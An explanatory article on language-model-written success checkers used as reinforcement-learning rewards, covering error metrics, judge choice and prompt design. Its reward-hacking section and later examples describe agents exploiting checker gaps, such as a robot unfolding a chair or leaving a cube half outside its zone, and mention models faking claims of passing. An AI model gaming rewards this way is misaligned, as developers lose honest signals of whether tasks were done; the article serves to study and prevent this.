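# Success checkers written by language models as rewards for reinforcement learning

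## What a generated success checker is

A success checker is a short program that examines an agent's actions or their results and returns 1 if the agent met its objective and 0 if not. Programmers have long written such programs by hand to score robots in simulators and agents on benchmarks. A generated success checker is one that a language model writes from an objective in ordinary language and a description of the environment. The 1 or 0 can serve as the reward for training an agent, such as a simulated robot arm, a character in a game, or a language model that books flights and edits software. Researchers also call the program a verifier, a success detector, a success predicate or a verification function.

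### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives some information about its environment and picks an action, which changes the environment's *state*, such as where objects are, which rows a database holds or which files exist. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. The agent collects numbers called *rewards*, and their total over the rollout is the *return*. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal version, in which a reward that arrives k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a constant below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, and its actions are mostly text, including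 tool calls.

The training algorithm pushes the policy toward whatever produced high numbers, so someone has to turn an objective stated in words, such as "put the mug in the drawer", into a rule that yields a number. This is hard to do well. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

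### From an objective to a function

Suppose the objective is "put the mug in the drawer and close the drawer", in a simulated kitchen. A language model might write this:

```python
def check(state):
    inside = state.is_inside("mug", "drawer")
    closed = state.opening("drawer") < 0.01   # metres
    return int(inside and closed)
```

The simulator provides the two query functions, `is_inside` and `opening`. The model has to pick the right functions and pass them the right object names. It also has to choose a threshold for "closed", here one centimetre, because the objective does not specify one.

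*SEES* (2026), a system that retrains robot policies on the skills they most often fail at, uses a language model to write one checker per task before training begins. A script fills a prompt template with the instruction, the identifiers of the relevant objects and fixtures, and documentation for the simulator functions that return their states and relations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then writes a Python function that returns true when the task is complete and false otherwise. For a grasping task, the function calls the simulator's own test of whether the robot is holding the object. During each training attempt, the function runs as the simulation proceeds, and the policy earns a reward of 1 at the first confirmed completion.

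For agents that use tools, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what information is used to write and run a checker. The system that writes the checker receives the task statement and the initial state of the environment. The finished checker later receives some combination of the initial state, the final state, and the record of the agent's messages and tool calls. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it gets the messages plus the database before and after the conversation. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it gets only the repository as the agent left it and has to run its tests there.

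In their setup, the model writes the checker before any attempt exists and without a reference solution to copy from, so it has to anticipate what agents will do. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, point out that a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a checker must accept all of them and reject everything else. The function above accepts a mug that ends up on its side and a drawer that the robot nudges shut with its elbow, because it tests only the result. If the model had added a line requiring the gripper to have touched the drawer handle, the robot would have received no reward for using its elbow.

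### Two things that are not success checkers

People often confuse a success checker with two of its relatives, and some systems use all three.

One kind of reward program gives graded credit. If the task is to put a mug in a drawer, the program might add a little reward as the gripper nears the mug, more once the mug leaves the table, and more again as it approaches the drawer. Graded credit helps a policy that has never succeeded, because better failures score higher than worse ones. But the total doesn't show whether the policy completed the task, since a policy that holds the mug above an open drawer until time runs out may still collect a respectable return. The best-known early systems in which language models write rewards, including Eureka and Text2Reward, produce programs of this kind.

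The other is a model judge, a language model or a vision-language model (which also takes images) that reads the transcript or camera frames of an attempt and gives the verdict itself. A checker puts the model's judgment into code, which a person can inspect before training starts and which normally gives the same verdict on the same evidence. A model judge requires a new call to the model for every attempt, but it can assess things that no state variable records, such as whether an agent was rude to a customer.

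*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, distinguishes between model-written checks, learned judges, and the tests of simulator state that come with simulation benchmarks. These categories overlap in practice. For example, *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in generated environments, tries using code to extract what changed in the environment and a language model that takes those changes into account when judging success.

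### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker makes a *false acceptance*, or false positive, when it returns 1 although the agent did not meet the objective. It makes a *false rejection*, or false negative, when it returns 0 although the agent met the objective.

To measure them, one needs a set of attempts with trustworthy verdicts, either from people or from a *reference checker*, usually the one that a benchmark's own developers supply. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts:

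| | Objective met | Objective not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker returns 1 | 21 | 7 (false acceptances) | 28 |
| Checker returns 0 | 9 (false rejections) | 63 | 72 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of successful attempts that the checker accepts, here 21 out of 30, or 70%. The *true negative rate* is the share of failed attempts that it rejects, here 63 out of 70, or 90%. Raw agreement, the share of all attempts that the checker labels correctly, is 84%, but this measure can be high even for a bad checker. A function that always returns 0 would be useless as a reward, yet it would agree with the truth on 70 of these 100 attempts.

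There are two common corrections. Yin and colleagues add the two rates and subtract 100, which gives 60 for the checker in the table, 0 for any function that always returns the same answer, and 100 for a perfect one. (They compute the rates for each task separately and then average over tasks.) Zhang and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

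κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the checker returns 1 on 28% of attempts, and the agent meets the objective in 30%. If the two were independent, they would agree on success in 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084 of cases and on failure in 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504, for a chance agreement of 0.588. The observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

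Some generated checkers crash or time out, and sometimes the model never writes one. Both research groups count a missing verdict against the checker, so a low score may reflect broken code as well as wrong verdicts.

These measures behave differently when success is rare, as it usually is early in training. Suppose the same checker, with the same two error rates, scores a beginner policy that meets the objective in only 30 of 1,000 attempts. It accepts 21 of the 30 successes and 97 of the 970 failures. Raw agreement rises to 89%, but kappa falls to about 0.25. The measure that Yin and colleagues use stays at 60 because it depends only on the two rates. The share of rewards that go to failed attempts matters most for training, but none of the three measures shows it directly. That share is now 97 of 118, compared with 7 of 28 before. Whether a true negative rate of 90% is good enough therefore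 depends on how often the policy succeeds.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, found the same effect in a comparison of model judges with human annotators. For kinds of violation that almost never occurred, several judges had a kappa near or below zero despite high raw agreement, because a few disagreements over the rare cases greatly lowered the score. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how common success was in the sample.

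### Reward hacking

The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the verdict is used. Li and colleagues note in the robotics survey that when a robot uses the verdict to decide when to stop, a false acceptance ends a single attempt too early, and when a benchmark uses it, the reported score is too high. When the verdict is a training reward, optimization can amplify the mistake.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) observe in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the most basic reinforcement learning method is essentially the same as fine-tuning the model on the attempts that scored 1. If the checker wrongly accepted some of those attempts, the model learns to imitate them too. It then produces more of them, they score 1 again, and the next round of training strengthens the tendency.

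Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward code tests and what the objective means. An agent can find such a gap by trial and error, without intending to cheat. One example comes from RoboGen, a system that generates robot tasks and their rewards. Li and colleagues report that one of its rewards, intended to make a robot fold a chair, encouraged it to unfold the chair instead.

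Like that reward, a yes-or-no success checker can have gaps. The same survey describes an audit of seven robot simulation benchmarks that found a checker that accepted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. A policy trained on that checker could earn full reward and a high measured success rate without learning to put the bottle in the bin.

### From robot simulators to language-model agents

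Having language models write reward code caught on in robotics in 2023, when systems such as Language to Rewards and Eureka used them to produce graded rewards or set the rewards' parameters. Yes-or-no functions appeared the same year. *Scaling Up and Distilling Down* (Ha, Florence and Song, 2023) had a language model write a test for each task, such as whether the hinge of a mailbox flag was up, but used the answers to label attempts and trigger retries rather than as a reward. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also generated the tasks themselves, continually inventing new simulated tasks with environment code, a reward function and a way to detect success.

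Researchers then applied the method to agents that are themselves language models. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues had a model write its own tool-use tasks, each with a verification function, and train on them. By 2026 researchers were generating whole environments for this purpose, and *CrossEnv* (2026) generates tasks that require an agent to coordinate work across several environments. Researchers were slower to measure how accurate the generated checkers are. VerifierBench and Veritas, which both score generated checkers against trusted ones across several kinds of agent task, appeared only in autumn 2026.

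The demand for generated checkers comes largely from a shortage of tasks. Li and colleagues explain in their survey of agent environments that a fixed set of training tasks has a fixed difficulty. Tasks far beyond the model's ability can make training unstable, and the model learns little from tasks it has already mastered. One remedy is to have a system generate new tasks as the agent improves, but each new task needs its own check, and people cannot write checks fast enough.

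People find it difficult to write reliable tests, even at a slower pace. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% of all the tasks. Tasks from real-world use mostly come with no tests.

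Giving this job to a language model removes the bottleneck but also removes a safeguard. When a person writes the task and a model writes the checker, any misunderstanding by the model at least conflicts with the task as written. Li and colleagues warn that when one model writes both, the two can share the same misreading. For example, a model that takes "close the drawer" to mean "push the drawer" may write a task and a checker that agree with each other, and a policy can then score 1 on every attempt while leaving the drawer ajar.

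## Choosing between a program, a model and a person as judge

Before asking a language model to write a checker, developers have to decide whether a program can judge the objective. Success at some objectives leaves a clear trace in a database or a simulator, while success at others depends on how something looks or whether a person would accept the result. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes the choice between a model judge and a program as a trade-off between range and reliability.

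### When code can check the objective

A program is a good judge when it can read the state that shows whether an attempt succeeded, when someone can list the requirements before seeing any attempts, and when training needs repeatable verdicts that take little compute. The third condition nearly always holds, since a single training step can involve a thousand attempts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list for AI training in general: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the verdict closely tracks quality. He argues that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

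A program is a good judge of some office tasks but not others. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for 33 desktop applications, along with programs that read each application's internal state. Suppose a task is to enter two values in adjacent spreadsheet cells. If an agent types both into one cell, the screen looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells will find one of them empty. If the task is instead to connect two boxes with an arrow in the diagram editor Draw.io, a program can confirm that the boxes, labels and arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right boxes. The researchers found 17 generated tasks with requirements that code could not fully check, and left them out of their 1,000-task benchmark.

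They also compared programs with a model judge on 120 finished attempts that people had judged. Both methods used the same checklists. The model judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the relevant steps and examined their screenshots. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 attempts and the model judge on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%, but tasks in the benchmark average about seven items, and one wrong item can flip the verdict on the whole task.

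This comparison favours code because the benchmark contains only tasks that code can check, and because the programs had already gone through a round of automated repair. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time, only about six percentage points more than the model judge.

### OMNI-EPIC and its separate success check

The judge in OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that invents its own simulated tasks, had to be chosen before the tasks were known. In each cycle, a language model proposes a task in words, and a model then writes Python code for a physics simulator. The code includes a graded reward and a separate function, `get_success`, that returns true or false. Reinforcement learning uses the graded reward to train a simulated R2D2 robot, which can drive, turn and jump. `get_success` runs only after training, to determine whether the robot has learned the task. If it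 has, the task joins an archive of solved tasks. If not, a model revises the reward or simplifies the world, and the robot tries again.

Faldor and colleagues first considered using a vision-language model as the judge. They gave it one snapshot per second of the robot's behaviour, the task description and the environment code, and asked for a yes or no. After preliminary tests they rejected it as too inaccurate, but did not publish an error rate. Their prompt may have contributed, because it instructed the model, when unsure, both to make an educated guess and to answer that the robot had failed. They expected vision-language models to improve, and named several settings where success would be hard to check with code: the real world, commercial video games whose internals are closed, and visual tasks such as building a castle or arranging boxes to look like an elephant.

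To test `get_success`, 50 online participants watched videos of the robot alongside the task descriptions. They agreed with the function 72.7% of the time. The paper does not separate false acceptances from false rejections or correct for chance agreement. In the run described most fully, the robot passed 16 of the 22 tasks it trained on. If people had accepted the same share at random, they would have agreed with the function about 60% of the time, so 72.7% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.31. Some of the disagreements may have been the participants' own mistakes, since exact positions are hard to judge from a video.

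Faldor and colleagues argue that the success function, `get_success`, is "less susceptible to reward hacking" than the reward function because it does not affect how the agent learns. This is partly right, since the training algorithm does not reward the robot for passing `get_success` and so does not directly push it to exploit the function's errors. But `get_success` still determines which tasks count as solved, and that affects later training. The system proposes new tasks based on what the robot has supposedly mastered, and it starts each one from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task. If `get_success` wrongly accepts a policy, training on a later task can therefore start from one that never learned the earlier task.

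Separating the success function from the reward also does little good when the model writes the same mistake into both. In one published task, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success function tests only whether the robot is touching the wall, and the reward gives a bonus the first time it does. A robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would get the bonus and pass the check.

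In another task, the robot must push a two-metre cube until it is "entirely within" a circular zone. The success function tests only whether the centre of the cube is inside. The reward includes a bonus under the same condition, and the episode ends as soon as it is met. A typical "success" therefore ends with about half of the cube still outside the zone. In both tasks, ordinary training on the reward produces behaviour that the check wrongly accepts, even though the robot never trains on the check.

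### How good vision-language judges have become

Vision-language models have improved since 2024, but their accuracy as judges of robots still depends on what the camera can show. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models on recordings of robot attempts. The best model averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. The models were reliable when a failure was apparent from which object had moved, but close to guessing when success depended on whether two things had made physical contact. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. A program in a simulator has a large advantage in judging contact because it can query contacts directly.

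The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the rate. *OSCAR* (2026), which generates video predictions of what a robot will do, uses GPT-5 to judge them from 32 frames each. On 100 real clips, half of them successes, GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 66% of the successes. In reinforcement learning, a judge like this would rarely reward a failure, but it would give no reward for about a third of the successes.

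Specialised training helps on familiar robots but may not help on new ones. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned an open model on about 52,600 records of robot attempts and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one type of robot. On attempts from labs and robots that were new to the judge, the advantage disappeared. The fine-tuned model had a 0.890 probability of scoring a random success above a random failure, compared with 0.900 for the original model. FailBench also found that all five specialised detectors it could compare with their own base models did worse than those models. Developers therefore need to test a vision-language judge on their own robot and tasks. SEES, for example, includes an audit of such a judge.

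### Letting a model read the program's findings

A model judge can read everything that a text-based agent does. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as the judge in a text-based kitchen game. The agent made up its own goals, some as loose as tidying up the kitchen. It discovered about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, too many for anyone to write a function for each by hand. On 100 attempts with human labels, ChatGPT wrongly accepted 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 9% of the successes. The experiments took about 550,000 calls to the model and cost about $4,400.

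A model judge can also use a program's output as evidence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared this arrangement with simpler ones in Agent World Model, their collection of generated applications with databases. The researchers trained agents with three kinds of judge:

- a model that reads only the record of the attempt;
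- code alone, which compares the database before and after the attempt and checks the agent's final answer;
- a model that reads both the record and the code's findings.

They then tested the agents on three outside benchmarks: τ²-bench, BFCLv3, which measures how well a model calls functions, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. The table gives scores in percent for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, before and after training.

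| Agent | Judge in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one try | τ²-bench, four tries | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No training | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Model alone | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code alone | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Model with code | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | No training | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Model alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
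| 8B | Code alone | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Model with code | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | No training | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Model alone | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code alone | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Model with code | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

Combining code and a model came first in every comparison except for one tie. The model alone beat code alone in 8 of the 12 comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe the model alone as the weakest option. On τ²-bench with one try, the largest agent improved only when it trained with the combination, and got worse with either the model or the code alone.

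The researchers attribute the poor results of code alone to imperfect environments. GPT-5.1 inspected a sample of 100 environments and found at least one bug in 74% of them, and about 4% of training attempts ran into runtime errors. In one example, an agent set out to create a routine and the environment malfunctioned. The database looked the same before and after, so strict code would have returned 0, but the record of the attempt showed that the agent had achieved the goal. In another example, an agent created a duplicate event after a misleading error and added a session to the duplicate. Each later call succeeded, so a model reading only the record could easily have judged the attempt a success, but the code showed that the intended event had not changed.

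Some of the combined judge's lead over code alone may come from partial credit, because the combined judge could award 0.1 for partial completion, while code alone gave only 1 or 0. The result doesn't contradict OpenComputer, where programs beat a model judge. Those programs had been repaired and inspected real applications, whereas Agent World Model's checks ran in generated software that often had bugs.

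A model judge also has to be repeatable, because otherwise the same behaviour earns a reward one time and nothing the next. Wang and colleagues gave three models the code's findings and had each model judge 100 attempts five times. The table below uses Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two verdicts per attempt.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict all five times (completed or not) | 90.8% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
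| Agreement between pairs of verdicts | 95.5% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.728 |
| Same verdict all five times (four categories) | 82.7% | 65.0% | 69.5% |

Even the most consistent judge changed its verdict at least once on 9.2% of the attempts. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake five times. A policy can also learn to exploit a model judge, as it can exploit code.

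Cost is now a weaker argument against model judges. In 2023, Colas and colleagues paid about 0.8 cents per call. With GPT-5 as the judge, Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for up to 1,024 verdicts, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

### Rebuilding the environment so that code can read it

When code lacks the information to check success, developers can change the environment instead of adding a model. A checker for a live website usually has no access to the site's database. The site may also block automated visitors, and an agent learning by trial and error could do real damage there. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) have a coding agent build a working copy of the site from screenshots. The coding agent writes the pages, the database and a Python library for querying it, then clicks through the copy in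 a browser and fixes what doesn't work. This takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site on average.

A language model then writes tasks for the copy, each with a validation program. One task is to find the name and minimum price of the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. Its program runs the same search through the Python library, which confirms that the task is possible and produces the correct answer. The checker tests whether the agent's reply contains that answer. The researchers generated 7,400 tasks on 149 sites.

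Graduate students examined 30 tasks and judged that 90% could be done as described, but that the checker gave the right verdict in only 76% of cases. With a sample this small, the checker's true accuracy could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. The most common fault was that resetting the database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Running the validation program again fixes this. Rebuilding failed altogether for 39 of 136 sites, often because the copy lacked a working script to start its server. Sites that rely on video or documents are especially hard to reproduce.

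Even so, training on the copies helped on other websites. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on attempts that passed the checkers, and left full reinforcement learning for later work. On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.88% to 13.94% and Llama-3.2-3B from 3.03% to 12.73%. Both also improved on Mind2Web-Online, which uses live websites. The researchers had no access to those sites' databases, so they had to use a model judge to score the results.

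Chae and colleagues also compared their method with PAE, which trains on the original sites with generated tasks and a vision-language judge. Their agents improved more, and more steadily, than PAE's. In one of their examples, PAE's judge accepted an attempt that never reached the intended recipe page, because the answer contained information that seemed relevant. But the two methods differ in their environments and tasks as well as their judges, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of code. Chae and colleagues generate tasks with a single well-defined answer, which makes checking easier but leaves out much of what people do on the web.

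### Where people fit in

People can judge objectives that nobody knows how to turn into a list of requirements, but they are too slow and expensive to judge every attempt during training. Faldor and colleagues paid participants $0.25 per verdict, and each verdict took less than a minute. At that rate, judging the 1,024 attempts in one of Agent World Model's training steps would cost $256, and the full 96 steps would cost almost $25,000. Reading a long record of tool calls would probably take more than a minute. People also disagree with one another. The students who examined the recreated websites had a kappa of 0.61.

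Human judgment is therefore best spent on a sample of attempts, to find out whether a program or model is good enough to judge the rest. The evidence so far suggests the following choices:

| Kind of objective | Example | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in readable state and the requirements are clear | A mug in a closed drawer; two values in adjacent cells | A program |
| The result is in readable state, but the environment often malfunctions | Creating an event in a generated calendar application | A model that reads the program's findings |
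| The state exists, but the checker has no access to it | Finding the cheapest listing on a live website | A program in a rebuilt copy, or a model judge if rebuilding fails |
| Success depends on physical contact | Fitting two parts together | A program that queries contacts in a simulator; people or extra sensors on a real robot |
| Success depends on appearance or layout | An arrow joining two boxes; boxes that look like an elephant | A vision-language model, after people have checked a sample of its verdicts |
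| The goal is loose, but the full record is in text | Tidying up a kitchen in a text game | A language model, after people have checked a sample of its verdicts |
| People do not agree on what counts as success | Whether a joke is funny | People, on a small number of attempts |

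## Writing the prompt that produces the checker

Once developers have decided that a program can judge an objective, they prompt a language model to write the program. The prompt must include the objective, what the environment contains, what the program can read when it runs, and what form its verdict should take.

### An early prompt: finishing a half-written file

For their 2023 robot system, Ha and colleagues gave GPT-3 an unfinished Python file. The file opened with import statements that named the simulator's query functions. Several worked examples followed, each with a task in a comment, an indented list of the objects in the scene and their parts, and a finished function that returned true or false. The file ended with a new task and its objects, and GPT-3 wrote the function to check it, which took the simulator's state at the start and end of the attempt as input.

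The query functions handled most of the geometry, so GPT-3 only had to choose the right ones and combine them. One returned whether two objects were touching. Another pair tested whether a joint was near one end of its range, which covers lids, doors and buttons. `check_inside` drew a box around each object and returned true if at least 75% of the first object's box lay within the container's.

One pair of worked examples covered a detail that instructions often leave out, whether a door should end up open or closed. For "move the sock into the washing machine", the function required the sock to be inside and the door to be closed. A comment explained that the door presumably started closed and so had to be closed again afterwards. When the instruction added "with the washing machine opened", the function did not check the door. Ha and colleagues found that written reasoning like this improved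 the results. They also used a separate prompt to make vague tasks specific before any code was written. Given "send the amazon package for return", GPT-3 answered that the robot should open the mailbox, put the package inside, raise the flag and close the lid.

Ha and colleagues compared how well three models wrote success conditions, with ten samples per task. GPT-3 got the condition right 91.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 10.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In a separate test on the mailbox task, GPT-3's checks were right every time for all four subtasks. The percentages don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. For the final evaluation of their robot, Ha and colleagues used success functions they had written by hand.

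### A full prompt for the mug and the drawer

The following example is constructed. A robot works in a simulated kitchen where the drawer starts closed, and its objective is "put the mug in the drawer and close it". (A real counterpart exists in LIBERO-10, a set of ten robot tasks that *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) uses to test general-purpose models. One of its tasks is to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close it.)

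Suppose that a developer gives the model only the objective and a list of query functions. The model might write this:

```python
def check(before, after):
    return int(after.opening("drawer") < 0.01)   # metres
```

This function tests only the last thing the objective mentions, so it accepts an empty closed drawer. Because the drawer starts closed, a robot that never moves earns a reward of 1, while one that opens the drawer and fails to close it earns 0. Training would therefore discourage the robot from starting the task.

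A fuller prompt could look like this:

```text
Write a Python function that checks whether a robot completed a task.

OBJECTIVE
Put the mug in the drawer and close it.

CONDITIONS
Before writing code, list in comments everything that must be true at
the end for the task to count as done. Then imagine that all of it is
true, but the person who gave the instruction is unhappy with the
result. Add the condition that was missing.

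ENVIRONMENT
Objects: "mug", "drawer", "counter", "gripper". The drawer starts closed.
state.is_inside(a, b)    True if at least 75% of a's volume is inside b
state.opening(a)         how far drawer a is open, in metres
state.in_contact(a, b)   True if a and b are touching
state.is_broken(a)       True if a has cracked or shattered

EVIDENCE
The function runs once, one second after the robot stops. It receives the states before and after the attempt, but not the robot's actions, commands or messages.

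OUTPUT
Return only code, with the signature check(before, after). The function
returns 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.

LIMITS
Do not require a particular route, grasp, position or orientation unless
the objective asks for one. Use only the functions above. If none of
them can test a condition, say so in a comment and leave it untested.
```

With this prompt, the model might write:

```python
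def check(before, after):
    # The mug is in the drawer.
    # The drawer is closed.
    # Taken for granted: the mug is not broken.
    inside = after.is_inside("mug", "drawer")
    closed = after.opening("drawer") < 0.01
    broken = after.is_broken("mug")
    return int(inside and closed and not broken)
```

The new function rejects the empty drawer. It also rejects a mug that the robot cracked by slamming the drawer on it, although the objective never mentions breakage. The breakage condition comes from the instruction to imagine an unhappy person. Asking only for a list of success conditions would probably have produced just the first two.

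### Turning the objective into conditions

Some systems make this a separate step and give each condition its own function. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates software environments for training tool-using agents. A model turns each task into a checklist, then writes one function per item. Each function reads the final state of the environment and returns true or false. Small functions are easier for a model to write than one large one. EnvScaler uses the share of functions that pass as the reward, whereas a binary reward would require all of them to pass.

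The code for a checklist item can be wrong even when the item is right. In one published task, set in a messaging application, the agent has to resend a failed invitation to Gabby Fields, link the new message to an existing conversation, and delete the failed message. The checklist correctly requires the new message to be linked to that conversation, but the function tests only that the conversation no longer points to the failed message. According to the delete tool's documentation, deleting a message also removes references to it, so the agent can pass this item without linking anything. In a run published with the task, the agent linked the new message to a different conversation and then deleted the failed message, which would have satisfied the check.

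Another of the task's nine functions checks for any contact named Gabby Fields with the right phone number. A different user already has that contact when the task begins, so the function returns true before the agent acts, as happened with the closed drawer. A prompt can guard against this by including the initial state and asking the model which conditions already hold.

### Describing the environment

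The most complete description of an environment is its source code, which Eureka, a 2023 system that generates graded rewards, includes in its prompt. The code shows exactly how the simulator computes and stores each variable, but it can be very long, and the model has to work out what the numbers mean in space. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025), Turcato, Iovino and colleagues consider the geometry of a task very hard to infer from code. They give GPT-4 the code of a base class and documentation of its functions for contacts and positions. They also have the user describe success and failure in words, including the geometry. GPT-4 then extends the class and fills in a true-or-false field called `task_solved`.

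A shorter option, used in Text2Reward, is an outline of the environment's classes that lists the objects and their attributes without the code behind them. This stops the model from inventing variables, but the model may not be able to tell from a name and a type whether a joint value of 0 means open or closed.

When the prompt documents query functions, as in the mug example and the template that *SEES* uses, the model doesn't have to do the geometry. The resulting checker is also easy for a person to review, because it reads much like the objective. But it can test only what the functions cover. If the kitchen simulator had no `is_broken` function, no wording of the prompt could make the checker detect a cracked mug. The last line of the prompt would at least make the model write a comment, which would show the developer what to add. The checker also inherits every definition in the documentation,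 such as the rule that 75% counts as inside.

When the model can run commands, developers can let it explore the environment instead of describing everything in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues do this for τ²-bench, the benchmark of customer-service tasks, with Veritas, their system for generating checkers for agent tasks. The model gets the initial database as a file and may refer only to fields it has confirmed are there.

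### Stating the evidence and the form of the answer

The prompt also has to state what the function will receive and when it will run. In LIBERO, the checker runs after every movement command, and the episode ends in success as soon as its conditions hold. A function written for the end of an attempt can give the wrong result when it is run this way. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that accepted a stack of three blocks while it was already toppling. The paper's repaired version requires the conditions to hold for one second. In the mug prompt, the function runs one second after the robot stops, which has a similar effect.

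When the agent is a language model, the evidence can include its own messages, which are easy to fake. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an environment that trains models to write programs with proofs of correctness. The reward comes only from the environment's record of the proof checker's output, so a model gains nothing by claiming that its program passed.

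*CORE* (2026), a method for training agents that operate software, does the opposite and gives the function only the list of actions. Its prompt supplies a template of `if` statements that each test for one action and return false if it is missing. This works even when no one can read the application's state. But the list doesn't show whether the actions had the intended effect, and an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route may fail the check. EnvScaler checks the final state for these reasons.

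The signature and return rule matter because a function with the wrong arguments gives no verdict. The required form depends on what will call the checker. For τ²-bench, Veritas prompts the model for a function `judge(messages, db_before, db_after)` that returns true or false. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it prompts for a shell script that exits with code 0 if the agent succeeded and any other code if it failed.

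### What the checker must not require

The audit by Song and colleagues shows how often people get this part wrong. They used a language model to compare instructions with success checkers for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks, then built the suspicious situations in simulation and ran the original checkers on them. They found 61 flaws, of which 40 led to false acceptances and 21 to false rejections:

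| Cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker omits a condition | 17 | A bottle that the robot lifts but never shakes counts as shaken |
| It reads an indirect signal | 16 | A computer mouse counts as placed on a stand because the gripper has received the command to open |
| It adds a requirement | 15 | Two bottles have to end up at the centre of the table, although the instruction only says to pick them up |
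| Its geometry is too loose | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| It gives its verdict too early | 3 | A toppling stack counts as a stack |

The benchmarks' designers had tested many of these checkers on scripted demonstrations, which complete each task in the expected way. Such tests do not reveal requirements that a checker adds to the task. For example, one checker for placing a stapler on a mat required a particular rotation that the instruction does not mention. A robot policy called Evo-1 received no credit on this task, but succeeded in most attempts after the researchers removed the requirement.

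A prompt's examples can also introduce indirect signals. In the file that Ha and colleagues gave to GPT-3, the sample function for "release the cup" checks whether both fingers are touching the handle and whether the gripper's command is to open. A gripper holding the cup by its body would pass as soon as it received the command, before the fingers moved. A model that imitates this example would repeat the mistake in other tasks. The mug prompt avoids the problem by not giving the function the gripper's commands.

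Song and colleagues repair an overly strict checker by deleting every condition that the instruction does not mention. Taken literally, this rule would also delete the test for a broken mug and, in the washing machine example, the test that the door is closed. A literal rule suits a benchmark, because anyone can tell from the instruction what the score depends on. But if the checker were used as a training reward, a robot would be rewarded even when it cracked the mug, and would learn that this is acceptable.

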